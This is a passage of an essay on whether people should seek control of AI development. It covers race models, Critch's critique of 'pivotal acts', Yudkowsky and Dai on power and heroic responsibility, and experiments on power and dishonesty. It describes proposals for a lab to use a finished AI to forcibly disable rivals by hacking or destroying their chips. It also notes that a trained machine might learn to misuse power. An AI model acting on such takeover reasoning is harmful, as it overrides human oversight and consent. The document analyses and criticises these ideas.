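Under one possible rule, anyone who sincerely fears AI should try to take control of it if she believes she would handle it better than whoever would otherwise control it. Rule consequentialists think a rule is right only if its general acceptance would do at least as much good as general acceptance of any alternative rule.

Democracies manage well enough with candidates who stand because they think they would govern best, even though only one can win, so that alone isn't a sufficient objection to several people trying to control AI. Elections work because voters compare the candidates, and because extra candidates don't make the office more dangerous. In the AI race, nobody compares the competitors' judgement. In the 2013 model, the team that best combines ability with a willingness to skip precautions wins, and each extra competitor usually makes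 the others skip more.

Adding the condition that people should seek control only if they are the best person for the job would not help much. People would have to decide for themselves whether they meet it, and everyone who now wants to lead a lab would presumably decide that they do.

A better rule would be to help the most careful existing project. If everyone followed it, there would be fewer teams and less enmity between them, and both changes reduce the danger in most versions of the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge for this reason. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in its 2018 Charter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the Charter's concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares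 its values comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and its founders began with a low opinion of their only serious competitor.

The best reply to this is that a rule of staying out would also fail if only conscientious people followed it, because they would leave the field to people who did not worry about extinction. A founder who refuses to do that is not unreasonable. But founders have only partly faced that situation. Anthropic's founders left a company whose leaders had warned about AI, and DeepMind's founders had given warnings even earlier. Sincere believers have largely been competing with one another, and the rule of seeking control gave each of them a reason to carry on.

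Many of them could instead agree to hold back as long as the others do, and let the others verify that they are doing so. Nobody who follows this rule gives up the lead to a careless rival, because the obligation ends when a rival breaks the agreement. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators was a small step of this kind, although it concerned inspection rather than the speed of development.

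### Planning to stop everyone else

The most ambitious way to take charge is to use a finished AI to prevent anyone else from building one. Writers on AI risk call a single decisive step of this kind a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for it. They reasoned that AGI could kill everyone unless its builders were extremely careful, and that if the first group to build it safely let other projects continue, one of them would eventually build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force, perhaps by hacking them or by sending tiny machines to destroy their chips.

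Critch accepted both premises, with the small correction that the world would be the one letting the other projects continue. He rejected the conclusion because the company that builds AGI does not have to do everything itself. Long before it builds AGI, it will have systems impressive enough to alarm influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

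He also argued that the plan does harm years before anybody carries it out. Employees change jobs, so other companies will find out that a lab means to destroy their equipment, and they will race harder out of fear. The lab will have to recruit people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and these recruits will start to suspect each other as the lab grows. If it builds a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop it. In the terms of the 2013 model, the plan raises every rival's *e*, because losing the race now means being shut down.

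A pivotal act also fits the unilateralist's curse very well, because a single developer could carry it out and it might be impossible to undo. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most of them will never be able to attempt such an act. But if even ten could, and the act were a mistake with a value of −1, the chance that at least one would try it is 82 per cent by the earlier calculation.

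Readers of Critch's post replied that he was too optimistic about outsiders. One wrote that people who favour a pivotal act expect most organisations not to worry about extinction, and that telling them the problem is the United Nations' job does not help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter added, while agreeing that advocating aggressive unilateral action has downsides. Another thought most supporters of a pivotal act would admit it will probably fail, but consider regulation even less likely to work. Critch answered part of this in a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which proposes that many people and institutions change the world's course through many separate acts. He conceded that this takes more coordination, but thought it would involve less extreme risks.

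These replies answer Critch's claim that outsiders can be persuaded, but not his claim that the plan provokes rivals, which would hold even if every government were hopeless. A lab could try to keep its intentions secret, but then it could not reassure anyone, and the secret would last only until a departing employee revealed it.

The events of 2026 have since partly tested how outsiders respond to evidence. After AI agents attacked real companies, the heads of six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee but, as Gan points out, it contains no penalties and no rules on speed. In his model, making every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent, because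 the labs undo part of the benefit by racing faster. Adding a common rule on pace lowers it to 4 per cent. Governments and companies have responded to alarming evidence, as Critch expected, but not yet with anything that would remove the reason to race.

In 2022 Critch was reassured that the successful labs did not seem to endorse pivotal acts. When Altman described the idea to his staff in October 2026, he said he was against it, which is what Critch would want him to say. But a rival cannot check whether OpenAI would still oppose pivotal acts once it was far enough ahead to attempt one.

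## Whether a self-interested motive discredits the argument

A rival who doubts that Altman would keep his word once he was far ahead is questioning his motives, much as Sutskever and Brockman did in 2017. But even if a founder wants control of AI only because she likes power, her argument could still be sound. It concerns the danger, the other developers and the difference she would make, and none of those facts depends on why she mentions them. Logic textbooks call it an ad hominem fallacy to reject an argument because of who makes it.

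*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. Fisher, a smoker himself, pointed out that smoking might not be the cause of smokers' lung cancer, because some gene could produce both the disease and a taste for tobacco. His habit did not make the gene theory false. Further evidence refuted it, such as the lower risk among people who gave up smoking. But a politician who could not follow the statistics would still have been wise to give more weight to an expert who did not smoke.

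### What a motive does tell other people

When a founder says that she would handle AI better than whoever would otherwise control it, nobody can check the claim in advance. Most people therefore have to decide how much weight to give her opinion of herself.

An invented example shows how much a candidate's self-interest can weaken her opinion as evidence. Suppose five people might lead AI development, and an observer initially gives each a 20 per cent chance of being the best choice. A neutral expert who knows all five would name a particular candidate 80 per cent of the time if she were the best and 20 per cent of the time if she were not. If the expert names her, the chance that she is the best rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The candidate would name herself 95 per cent of the time if she were the best and 80 per cent of the time if she were not. If she names herself, the chance rises only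 to 23 per cent. Even if she is sincere, her opinion is weak evidence because she would probably hold it anyway.

The founder should discount her own opinion too, because people who reach a conclusion because they want it can still believe that the evidence led them there. In the earlier test, she had a one in five chance of gaining control and her entry added one point of risk, so she needed an advantage of 5 points over the alternative controller to break even. If she estimates her advantage at 10 points but is biased in her own favour by more than 5, she should stay out. Her motive gives much less reason to doubt premises that other people can check, such as whether rival labs are still building AI.

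Motives also help to predict what someone will do once in charge. They are hard to see at first, because a founder who wants AI to be safe and a founder who wants to rule both hire researchers, raise billions and warn about careless competitors. The two behave differently only when safety would mean losing the lead, or when it is time to give up command. Good conduct in a lab's early years is therefore weak evidence about its leader, and how the leader acts when restraint requires a sacrifice is much better evidence. OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model in 2026 is evidence of this better kind. Predicting a leader's conduct also matters less when somebody else can step in, since a greedy chief executive whom a regulator can shut down may behave better than a kind one who answers to nobody.

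Finally, other people have to decide whether to rely on someone who seeks control of AI because she understands its risks. In the race models, teams cut more corners when they fear a rival's victory, and they will fear hers if they think she wants power, even if they are wrong. Her sincerity can't reassure them, because people who have deceived themselves are sincere too. A binding commitment would reassure them more. According to Altman, Musk refused to sign a contract that would have limited his control of OpenAI.

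### Yudkowsky's honest revolutionary

In two essays from October 2008, *Why Does Power Corrupt?* and *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky set out a theory of why sincerity is such a poor guide.

He supposes that in small prehistoric tribes, a man with power could take more wives and give his children more of the meat, so he left more descendants. But nobody would help a man gain power if he said he wanted it for this, and people are not perfect liars. A man who honestly believed that the present leaders were corrupt and that the tribe needed him instead would be more convincing. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe this while they are powerless and enjoy the privileges of power once they have it.

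The young revolutionary in this story means every word he says about the tribe and has no secret plan. Yudkowsky stresses that living things act on tendencies that happened to give their ancestors more descendants, and do not aim, even unconsciously, at having as many descendants as possible. After the revolutionary wins, he enjoys power, and it seems only fair to him that he should be rewarded and that his children should get more help than other people's. He may still believe that he clings to office for everyone's good. Yudkowsky's moral is that people corrupted by power are not "evil mutants", and that nobody should assume they lack the same tendency.

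He describes drafting his side of the story after a reporter had written an unfair article about him. He realised that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would challenge him. The mere thought gave him a rush of pleasure as strong as the pleasure of discovery. He recognised what it was and sat still for a few minutes until it passed.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of times they resisted it, and that a leader who now abuses his power may have dozens of them. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought each refusal deserved praise, but that nobody should trust a person as a benevolent tyrant because of a few anecdotes, without a systematic record recommended by neutral third parties. By that standard, a chief executive's own account of the revenue he has given up for safety is weak evidence until an outsider has checked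 it.

The founding of OpenAI resembles Yudkowsky's story. Its founders thought that the people leading AI at the time could not be trusted and that the world needed someone better. But an honest reformer who was right about the old rulers would have said the same, so neither the resemblance nor a founder's own conviction shows which kind of revolutionary the founder is.

### Why he wants firm rules

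If a biased mind would conclude that it should seize power whether or not that was true, its conclusion is little evidence that it should. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* therefore proposes a rule that nobody should "cheat to seize power", even if everyone else really would be better off. Yudkowsky did not limit the rule to cases where the benefit only seems real, because people would claim that the benefit in their own case was real.

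A rule like this gives up some real opportunities to do good, and whether the loss is worth it depends on how bad people's judgement is. Suppose seizing power seems right to someone on ten occasions, but would do one unit of good on three of them and one unit of harm on the other seven. Acting every time would do four units of net harm, while following the rule would do no harm and forgo three units of good. If seven occasions were good and three bad, following the rule would forgo four units of net good. Yudkowsky does not estimate the real proportion, so the case for the rule rests on history, in which many revolutionaries turned out like the rulers they replaced.

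He presents the rule as a way of getting good results, because people who know their judgement is unreliable in the moment will do better if they decide in advance which judgements not to act on. In *Ethical Injunctions* he illustrates the idea with an AI that has to shut down automatically, without its goal system reconsidering the decision, because the goal system may be what has gone wrong. Anthropic's promise to pause was supposed to be a commitment of this kind, but the company kept the power to rewrite it and used that power when its judgement of the competition changed.

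Philosophers often test such rules with cases in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. One possible reply is that no human can have the certainty the case requires, since the feeling of certainty comes from the same unreliable mind. Yudkowsky admits that this seems like a dodge. He notes that every legal system already accepts imprisoning some number of innocent people in order to catch the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down. Founders who say that humanity is lost without them are claiming this kind of certainty about a far harder question.

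The rule forbids only cheating, so it allows what most founders who acted on the argument for taking charge have done, which is to start a company and compete openly. It does forbid misleading co-founders about who will have control, or using a finished AI to destroy rivals' chips. Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, where he writes that someone who has overcome the temptation of power should not conclude that it is now safe for her to rule, but should look for plans that avoid seizing power at all. He admires George Washington for refusing a crown despite the temptation to be horrified at who else might get it. He concedes that a person could in theory have no ethical choice except to take the crown, but says she would face "a large burden of skepticism".

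One reader of that essay asked why anyone should refuse power if it corrupts everyone, since the person who refuses would be no worse than whoever takes it instead, and probably a little better for having seen the problem. Other readers gave two answers. Sometimes a refusal means that nobody gets the power, as when Washington declined to be king. And even if a rival would be just as corrupt, a person may do more good by staying honest without power than by taking it and becoming corrupt. The first answer applies to OpenAI in 2017, when the founders could deny Musk sole control without giving it to someone else, but not to a lab that considers closing in 2026, because its competitors would carry on. The second answer still applies there, if the person has something useful to do outside the lab.

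Yudkowsky made an exception for machines. He thought that a well-designed AI would not develop a taste for power, because that taste is a biological adaptation, and that such an AI might therefore be right to break rules that humans should keep. This exception once gave AI researchers a way around the prohibition, since they could tell themselves that the machine would rule instead of them. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, lists the plan of racing to build a friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one among Yudkowsky's harmful influences on the field, and adds that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it. The exception does not help the builders much, because they would still have to use ordinary human judgement to decide what the machine values and whether it was ready.

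### Whether the evolutionary story is true

Yudkowsky expected people to call his account a just-so story, meaning a plausible but untested tale about evolution. He also raised an objection he considered more important, which is that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly equal, with the adult men keeping any one of them from rising far above the rest. There may have been few positions of power to win, which would have weakened the selection his account depends on.

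His readers suggested several other reasons why powerful people behave badly. Those who rise to the top may have been ruthless from the start, because ruthlessness helped them get there. Or perhaps power doesn't change people, but their small flaws do more harm once they have it. A president's favouritism can harm millions of people rather than the dozen a manager's would, and a president has fewer equals who will tell him to stop. Another commenter argued that morality develops among people of roughly equal strength as a way to settle their conflicts, so someone much stronger than everyone else has less need to compromise, whatever his species evolved to want.

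In *SEQ RERUN: Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later discussion of the essay, a commenter thought ordinary learning was enough to explain why power corrupts. A ruler who takes a bribe gets something he enjoys, so he does it again. The thread also mentions rulers with odd ideas who believe they are doing good because their yes-men tell them so, and presents an official opposition as a good remedy.

Some of history's worst tyrants fit the evolutionary story badly. One reader observed that Hitler and Stalin seemed to use their power to gain more of it and to hurt imagined enemies, not to secure comfort or large families. Hitler did grow rich in office, but neither man is remembered mainly for greed. Another reader asked whether such rulers had betrayed their ideals at all. The young Stalin might have agreed that communism was worth sending many opponents to labour camps.

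Carl Shulman, who later helped to write the 2013 race model, raised the objection that matters most for choosing leaders. He wrote that people differ, partly for genetic reasons, in how generously they share money with strangers in experiments. If they also differ in how easily power corrupts them, some institutions may select better leaders than others. He added that Silicon Valley promotes a different sort of person than elections or the Chinese Communist Party do. Yudkowsky answered that he had yet to hear that all the chief executives of Silicon Valley were wise and benevolent, and that he had never called the temptation of power invincible.

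These explanations lead to different advice. If ruthless people are more likely to gain power, a gentle person who gains it by accident has little reason to worry about how she will use it, but she has good reason to worry if holding power changes people. If the problem is a lack of critics, she might avoid most of it by keeping people around her who can refuse her without being fired. Experiments have tried to separate the first two explanations, with mixed results.

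Most of this disagreement does not affect the case for firm rules. That case depends only on the claim that people who want power tend to feel justified in taking it when they are not, which also follows from several of the rival explanations. The case for making an exception for machines is weaker. If bad behaviour comes from unequal strength, or from learning to repeat whatever is rewarded, it does not require human ancestry. Labs train their models by rewarding some behaviours and not others, so a machine might learn to misuse power in the way the commenter described.

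### The wish to look good

A founder can do harm without wanting power. In *Managing risks while trying to do good* (2024), Dai argues that corruption and the use of altruism as a pretext explain only some of the harm that well-meaning people do. Nearly everyone wants status, including altruists, and society often grants it for trying to do good, long before the results are known. Waiting for the results would be impractical, because people need encouragement and influence while they work. But granting status early gives altruists a reason to appear to do good as well as to do it.

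The two aims conflict most over risk. A person who admits that a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster also admits that it does less good on average than it seems to. Dai writes that such a person will be tempted to play down the danger to others, and perhaps to herself.

Dai's theory predicts that estimates of the danger a founder's own lab adds, the *r* in the earlier formula, will be rare, vague and low. Founders speak more freely about the danger of AI in general. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Amodei as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Such warnings make a founder sound far-sighted, and the supplement suggests that in 2015 they also brought in money from donors who took them seriously, but a founder gains nothing by saying that her company has made its rivals hurry. Amodei has admitted that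 Anthropic's success accelerates the field, so the temptation to keep quiet is not irresistible, but he has not said by how much.

*Managing risks while trying to do good* also suggests that altruists make a habit of asking what risks they have overlooked, that organisations appoint people to manage risk, and that communities reward candour. Dai worries that rewarding candour would produce a show of caution, because outsiders can't easily tell a real risk assessment from one done for appearances. A commenter on the post pointed out that publicly asking for criticism of a project makes it look unusually dangerous next to projects whose leaders kept quiet. Dai himself had drafted an example of somebody who dodged a question about risk, but deleted it, partly because he did not want to damage the relationship. An employee with shares in a lab is unlikely to find candour easier.

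Dai has also applied the theory to himself. He writes that he argued against several mistaken ideas in the field but "perhaps not hard enough", because he had benefited from them. One was the idea that decision theory, the study of rational choice and a subject he already worked on, was the central philosophical problem in AI safety. He fears that people who build careers on solving some problem of advanced AI will find it harder to admit that there is no time to solve it without a long pause. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that values are in large part a status game, and that people seldom say so because admitting they are playing lowers their status.

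*Making Sense of the Death Race* adds an explanation based on who ends up in charge. Some people believed in 2015 that superintelligence would be extremely hard to make safe, and none of them founded OpenAI. The people who founded labs were those who could convince themselves that it would be all right. The supplement also notes that researchers now defend their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, which was not the reason they gave when OpenAI began. The emails support this, since Altman named Google as the competitor in 2015. The change is a warning sign, because a person who keeps a conclusion after replacing its main premise may never have based the conclusion on that premise. It is not proof, because Chinese AI has also improved a great deal since 2015.

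Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against the labs, and much of their argument about motives is openly guesswork about other people's minds. They compare Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe with the standard for bridges, which engineers design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. The comparison fairly shows how used to danger the industry has become. But when a bridge engineer refuses to build, the bridge usually doesn't get built, whereas Amodei thinks that if he refused, other developers would create the same danger. To show that he is deceiving himself, critics have to show that he is wrong about this, which takes them back to the argument's premises.

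Some founders have been frank about mixed motives. The supplement quotes Musk as saying in June 2025 that AI was happening with or without him, and that he would rather participate than watch. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, but said that even if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. The first remark is a short version of the argument for taking charge, but wanting to see the outcome would be a reason to join the race even if he made it no safer.

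### The quarrel over heroic responsibility

The idea of heroic responsibility comes from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Harry tells Hermione that reporting a danger to a teacher does not end her responsibility. If the teacher fails to act, he says, whatever happens is still Hermione's fault, and neither the school rules nor someone else being in charge is an excuse. The idea appeals to people who have watched institutions ignore a problem, and it easily leads them to think that if nobody competent is handling AI, they have to do it themselves.

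After OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss Altman, Wei Dai reassessed heroic responsibility on LessWrong. He thought that this idea, or an equivalent one that didn't come from Yudkowsky, was helping to produce a world in which several labs race towards superintelligence and force it on humanity without consent or political legitimacy, each saying that it is trying to save everyone. The idea also seemed to permit or even oblige Altman to fight his board if he believed that the directors were obstructing his mission. Dai said it might make sense if people could easily overcome their biases, but they mostly can't. Societies protect themselves from bad judgement with boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers. A person who feels she must get the job done regardless will override these protections when they get in the way, and people who admire her for it are in no position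 to object when somebody worse does the same.

Ben Pace, another LessWrong writer, replied that most powerful people are not taking heroic responsibility. He thought that Amodei and Altman intend to gain global influence, which is different from taking responsibility for the world, and that Altman especially wants power first. He had a weak impression that Hassabis wants power less than the others, and he thought responsibility had historically come closer to being Musk's main motive. Pace wanted people to take full responsibility for the largest thing they can manage. He did not think this meant using the most powerful means within reach, or that it normally leads people to the visible centres of power.

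Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether the difference mattered if power corrupts most people regardless of their intentions. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who came up with the idea of heroic responsibility, had originally proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world. If Yudkowsky had misapplied his own idea, Dai wanted to know what went wrong and why others would do better. Pace answered that building AGI did not look like a path to wealth and prestige at the time. That clears Yudkowsky of seeking either, but it doesn't explain why he still came to favour taking over the world.

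Other commenters thought that Dai had misread the idea of heroic responsibility. One said that Yudkowsky has written at length about keeping to ethical limits when the stakes are high, and that heroic responsibility means winning within those limits and without motivated reasoning. On this reading, founding a lab to join a doomed race and then squabbling over control of it is nearly the opposite of heroism. The same commenter saw nothing unusual in a founder using legal and honest means to resist dismissal. This is a good defence of the idea as Yudkowsky meant it, but Dai's complaint was about what people do with it. He compared spreading an idea that people will predictably misuse to building an AI that they will predictably misuse.

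Another participant suggested adding a safeguard, similar to the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, under which people would avoid acts that some notable group considers very harmful. Dai thought the combination was untried and might not work. The participant also doubted that boards and similar checks make much difference in the cases that matter. OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive in five days, which supports that doubt. But the episode also supports Dai, since the check failed partly because so many people felt entitled to override it.

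The bluntest reply was that bad people will not heed Dai's warning, so good people have no reason to heed it either. The commenter added that people can use clear thinking for evil ends too, yet nobody concludes that good people should think less clearly. Dai said he wanted to protect the customs and institutions that restrain bad people, not to warn bad people themselves. He thought admiration for heroic rule-breaking damages those restraints. His answer works where the restraints have some force, but they have none in the contest between American and Chinese labs, so good people there who hold back can rely only on each other.

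### Telling responsibility from ambition

Pace tried to explain how to tell people moved by responsibility from people who mainly want power. Those moved by responsibility, he suggested, remain recognisable to their earlier selves as they grow. They turn down power, money and prestige because these don't interest them, and sometimes give them up for ethical reasons. They keep working on a problem after most people would have given up or declared it solved. People who mainly want power change causes readily, because they care about the reward and many causes offer it. They follow fashion, take credit unfairly, exploit systems that others use in earnest, and work with whoever is powerful, however corrupt or incompetent.

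The signs are useful because outsiders can observe them, at least over several years, but they are easy to read selectively. Musk has worried about AI for more than a decade, but he founded a lab in the same month he called for a pause. Altman took both roles he had proposed to separate. Amodei says his company has made sacrifices for safety, yet it withdrew its promise to pause. Each of them can say that circumstances changed. An ambitious person can say the same, and can also deliberately display some of the signs once they become well known.

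Pace denied that power corrupts most people who have great influence, and offered Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as examples. Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, is a good example. Bacon is a poor choice, because Parliament removed him as Lord Chancellor in 1621 for taking money from people with cases before him. He admitted it but insisted that the gifts had never affected his judgements, and he may well have believed this. Watt invented his improved steam engine in obscurity, as Pace says, but after he had a patent and a rich partner he fought competing engine-makers in court for years.

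A more promising idea, which Pace credits to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is to consider the kind of power as well as the person. Petrov's power was constrained because he could do only one specific thing with it, while a billion dollars is unconstrained power because the owner can use it for almost anything. Many people therefore stand to gain by influencing the owner, so they have a reason to flatter or mislead him. Pace thinks this pressure distorts judgement, and that people who want to solve one particular problem will tend to prefer constrained power, since they have no use for power beyond that. The head of a frontier lab has a great deal of unconstrained power, and would have more if the lab succeeded. An inspector whose only authority is to block dangerous models is closer to Petrov.

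Pace also argued that good motives do not ensure that a founder can stop her own company. If the chief executive of a large AI company came to believe that it was harming the world, he would have to spend years dismantling or redirecting it, or leave and be replaced. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint. The same week, a researcher at Anthropic announced that he was leaving, and the company carried on. Pace may exaggerate a little, since OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work that summer. But pausing for a few weeks after an accident is much easier than closing, so a founder who counts on being able to stop should consider whether others would let her.

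### When self-doubt goes too far

All these warnings correct for the same bias, and they can overcorrect. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) by imagining creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm that their self-serving acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. The right correction depends on which way a person errs and by how much, and anxious, conscientious people may not err in the same way as the founders of technology companies.

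The people who heed warnings about motives are the ones who least need them. Suppose ten people could each lead a lab, five of them scrupulous, and an essay on how power corrupts persuades those five to stay out. There are now fewer competitors, which reduces the danger in most of the race models, but every lab has an unscrupulous leader. The models don't compare these two effects when leaders differ in character, and either could be larger. Yudkowsky's praise of Washington does not settle the question, because Washington's refusal of the crown did not leave others competing for it.

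Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have argued about this since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder had pledged his fortune to their causes and went to prison for fraud. In *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor condemns what FTX did but misses its urgency and its ambition to act on a world scale, which the contributor says the movement now sorely lacks. Another replies that this is why heroic responsibility is bad to encourage. The second contributor often thinks that way too, but writes that its record seems "quite bad" even without FTX, because it leads people to take on more than they can manage. Neither counts the successes and failures, and a fair count would be hard to make, because the harm done by a reckless project is easier to see than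 the harm of never starting a good one.

A commenter replying to Dai warns of "perpetual hyperskepticism", arguing that every useful idea is half-baked when new, so people who demand complete justification before acting will never make progress. The commenter still thinks that somebody must race to build a friendly AI while others try to ban the unfriendly kind. One can accept the point about new ideas without accepting the race, because people can correct a mistaken theory later, but a lab can't easily undo a competition it has started.

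Staying out can serve a person's interests too. It spares her years of work and the risk of public failure, and people generally blame those who cause a disaster more than those who might have prevented it. Someone who fears blame can talk herself into staying out as dishonestly as an ambitious person can talk herself into taking control. So a founder who distrusts her motives should not treat staying out as the unbiased choice. She could ask people who know her work and have nothing to gain from her decision what they would advise a stranger with the same record to do.

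## What experiments show about power and the people who seek it

Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt", but he did not say how. Holding power might change people, or people with worse morals might be keener to get it. It is also possible that people were never as good as they thought and had no real chance to find out until they gained power. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations one at a time.

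### Leaders who divided other people's money

Studying real leaders can't easily show whether power corrupts them, because a minister who takes bribes may have been dishonest before taking office. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by appointing leaders at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth real money, with one or three followers sitting in the same room. Leaders could accept a default split that slightly favoured them, give up 10 points so that the group as a whole gained, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180 in total.

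| Followers | Most the leader could take | What that cost each follower | Chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
| 3 | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| 1 | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| 3 | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

Participants were randomly assigned to each version, so the extra followers and options must have caused most of the increase. But this doesn't show that power changed anyone. Leaders with three followers could spread the harm across more people, and Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that these leaders may have felt they were harming each person less.

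The leaders with a fourth option also faced a bigger temptation. Suppose acting unfairly troubles a leader's conscience as much as losing 100 points would, however much he takes. He will turn down an unfair gain of 50 points and accept one of 150, even though his conscience hasn't changed. Bendahan and colleagues propose instead that power dulls leaders' consciences, so that breaking a social norm bothers them less. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but the followers lose the same amount in either case.

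A second experiment with 240 students compared what people said with what they did. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and everybody saw the result. The 168 leaders then each made fifteen decisions. After the fifth, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth they also received the more lucrative fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options.

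Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of acting selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then to 39, while for the others it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. Most of the increase came with the more lucrative option, and the rise after leaders gained extra followers was not statistically significant on its own.

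Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no evidence that honesty weakened the effect of extra power. A founder who is more honest than her rivals may therefore behave better than they would at first, but still get worse as she gains power.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) offers somewhat better evidence that power changes how people think. The experiment also varied how many followers leaders had and how many ways they could divide the money, but it measured their moral reasoning as well. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning, while leaders with more options acted more selfishly. Both results are relevant to the head of a frontier lab, who has many subordinates and a great deal of discretion.

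Field studies of politicians involve much more money than laboratory experiments. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) compared winners and runners-up in Indian state elections. Both groups had sought office, so the comparison largely removes the effect of who chooses to stand. The winners' declared wealth grew about 3 to 5 percentage points faster per year. This shows that office enriches people, which could happen without any change in their character.

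### Whether power brings out what is already there

Many psychologists think power frees people to act on whatever motives they already have. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, notes that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always predictably negative. It suggests the outcome may depend on the person.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues tested this idea with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in people with a strong one. On this evidence, giving power to a sufficiently conscientious founder might even improve her behaviour.

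This finding is hard to reconcile with the Swiss one, in which honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power. Both results could be right, because moral identity and honesty are different traits. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of their own power, while the Swiss leaders controlled other people's money, and feeling powerful may not have the same effects as being powerful. The Swiss experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from honesty, because 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting whether a trait weakens the effect of power. Given this evidence, conscientiousness seems a poor reason to give someone unchecked power.

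The desire for power also affects how people behave once they have it. *Power, testosterone, and risk‐taking* (Ronay and von Hippel, 2010) describes earlier experiments by Maner and colleagues (2007), who put some participants in a position of power and measured the risks they took. Power led people with little desire for it to take more risks and people who wanted it to take fewer. In a second experiment, the people who wanted power were cautious only when they could lose it. When their position could not be taken away, both groups took more risks.

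The caution in these experiments seems to be about keeping power. For ambitious founders whose rivals could overtake them at any time, the cautious way to keep the lead may be to release a model early, which protects their position but endangers everyone else. The result for irrevocable power is more worrying, because whoever commanded a decisive AI system might never have to fear losing power.

However, Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) found in four studies that people with insecure power took more risks than those with secure power. Because the results are mixed, nobody can say with confidence whether a threatened leader will be more careful than a secure one.

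### Who wants the job

In the experiments on leaders, researchers appoint people at random to exclude the effects of selection. To study selection, economists have used dice to measure the honesty of students who are about to choose a career.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than once in a hundred attempts. Students with totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want one.

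To test whether lying about dice predicts misconduct at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, rewarding them with sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over two years. Nurses who reported dice totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work. The link is modest and statistically weaker than the one for students, but it connects a laboratory measure to real misconduct.

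*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite pattern in Denmark. In the study, 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen silently guessed the result of a die roll, saw the result on a screen, and then reported what they had guessed. Each student did this 40 times and earned money for every correct guess.

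An honest student would be right one time in six. A student who cheats in a fraction *θ* of the rounds always wins those and wins a sixth of the rest, so her expected share of wins is *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/6. Solving for *θ* gives

***θ* = 6/5 × (wins/40 − 1/6).**

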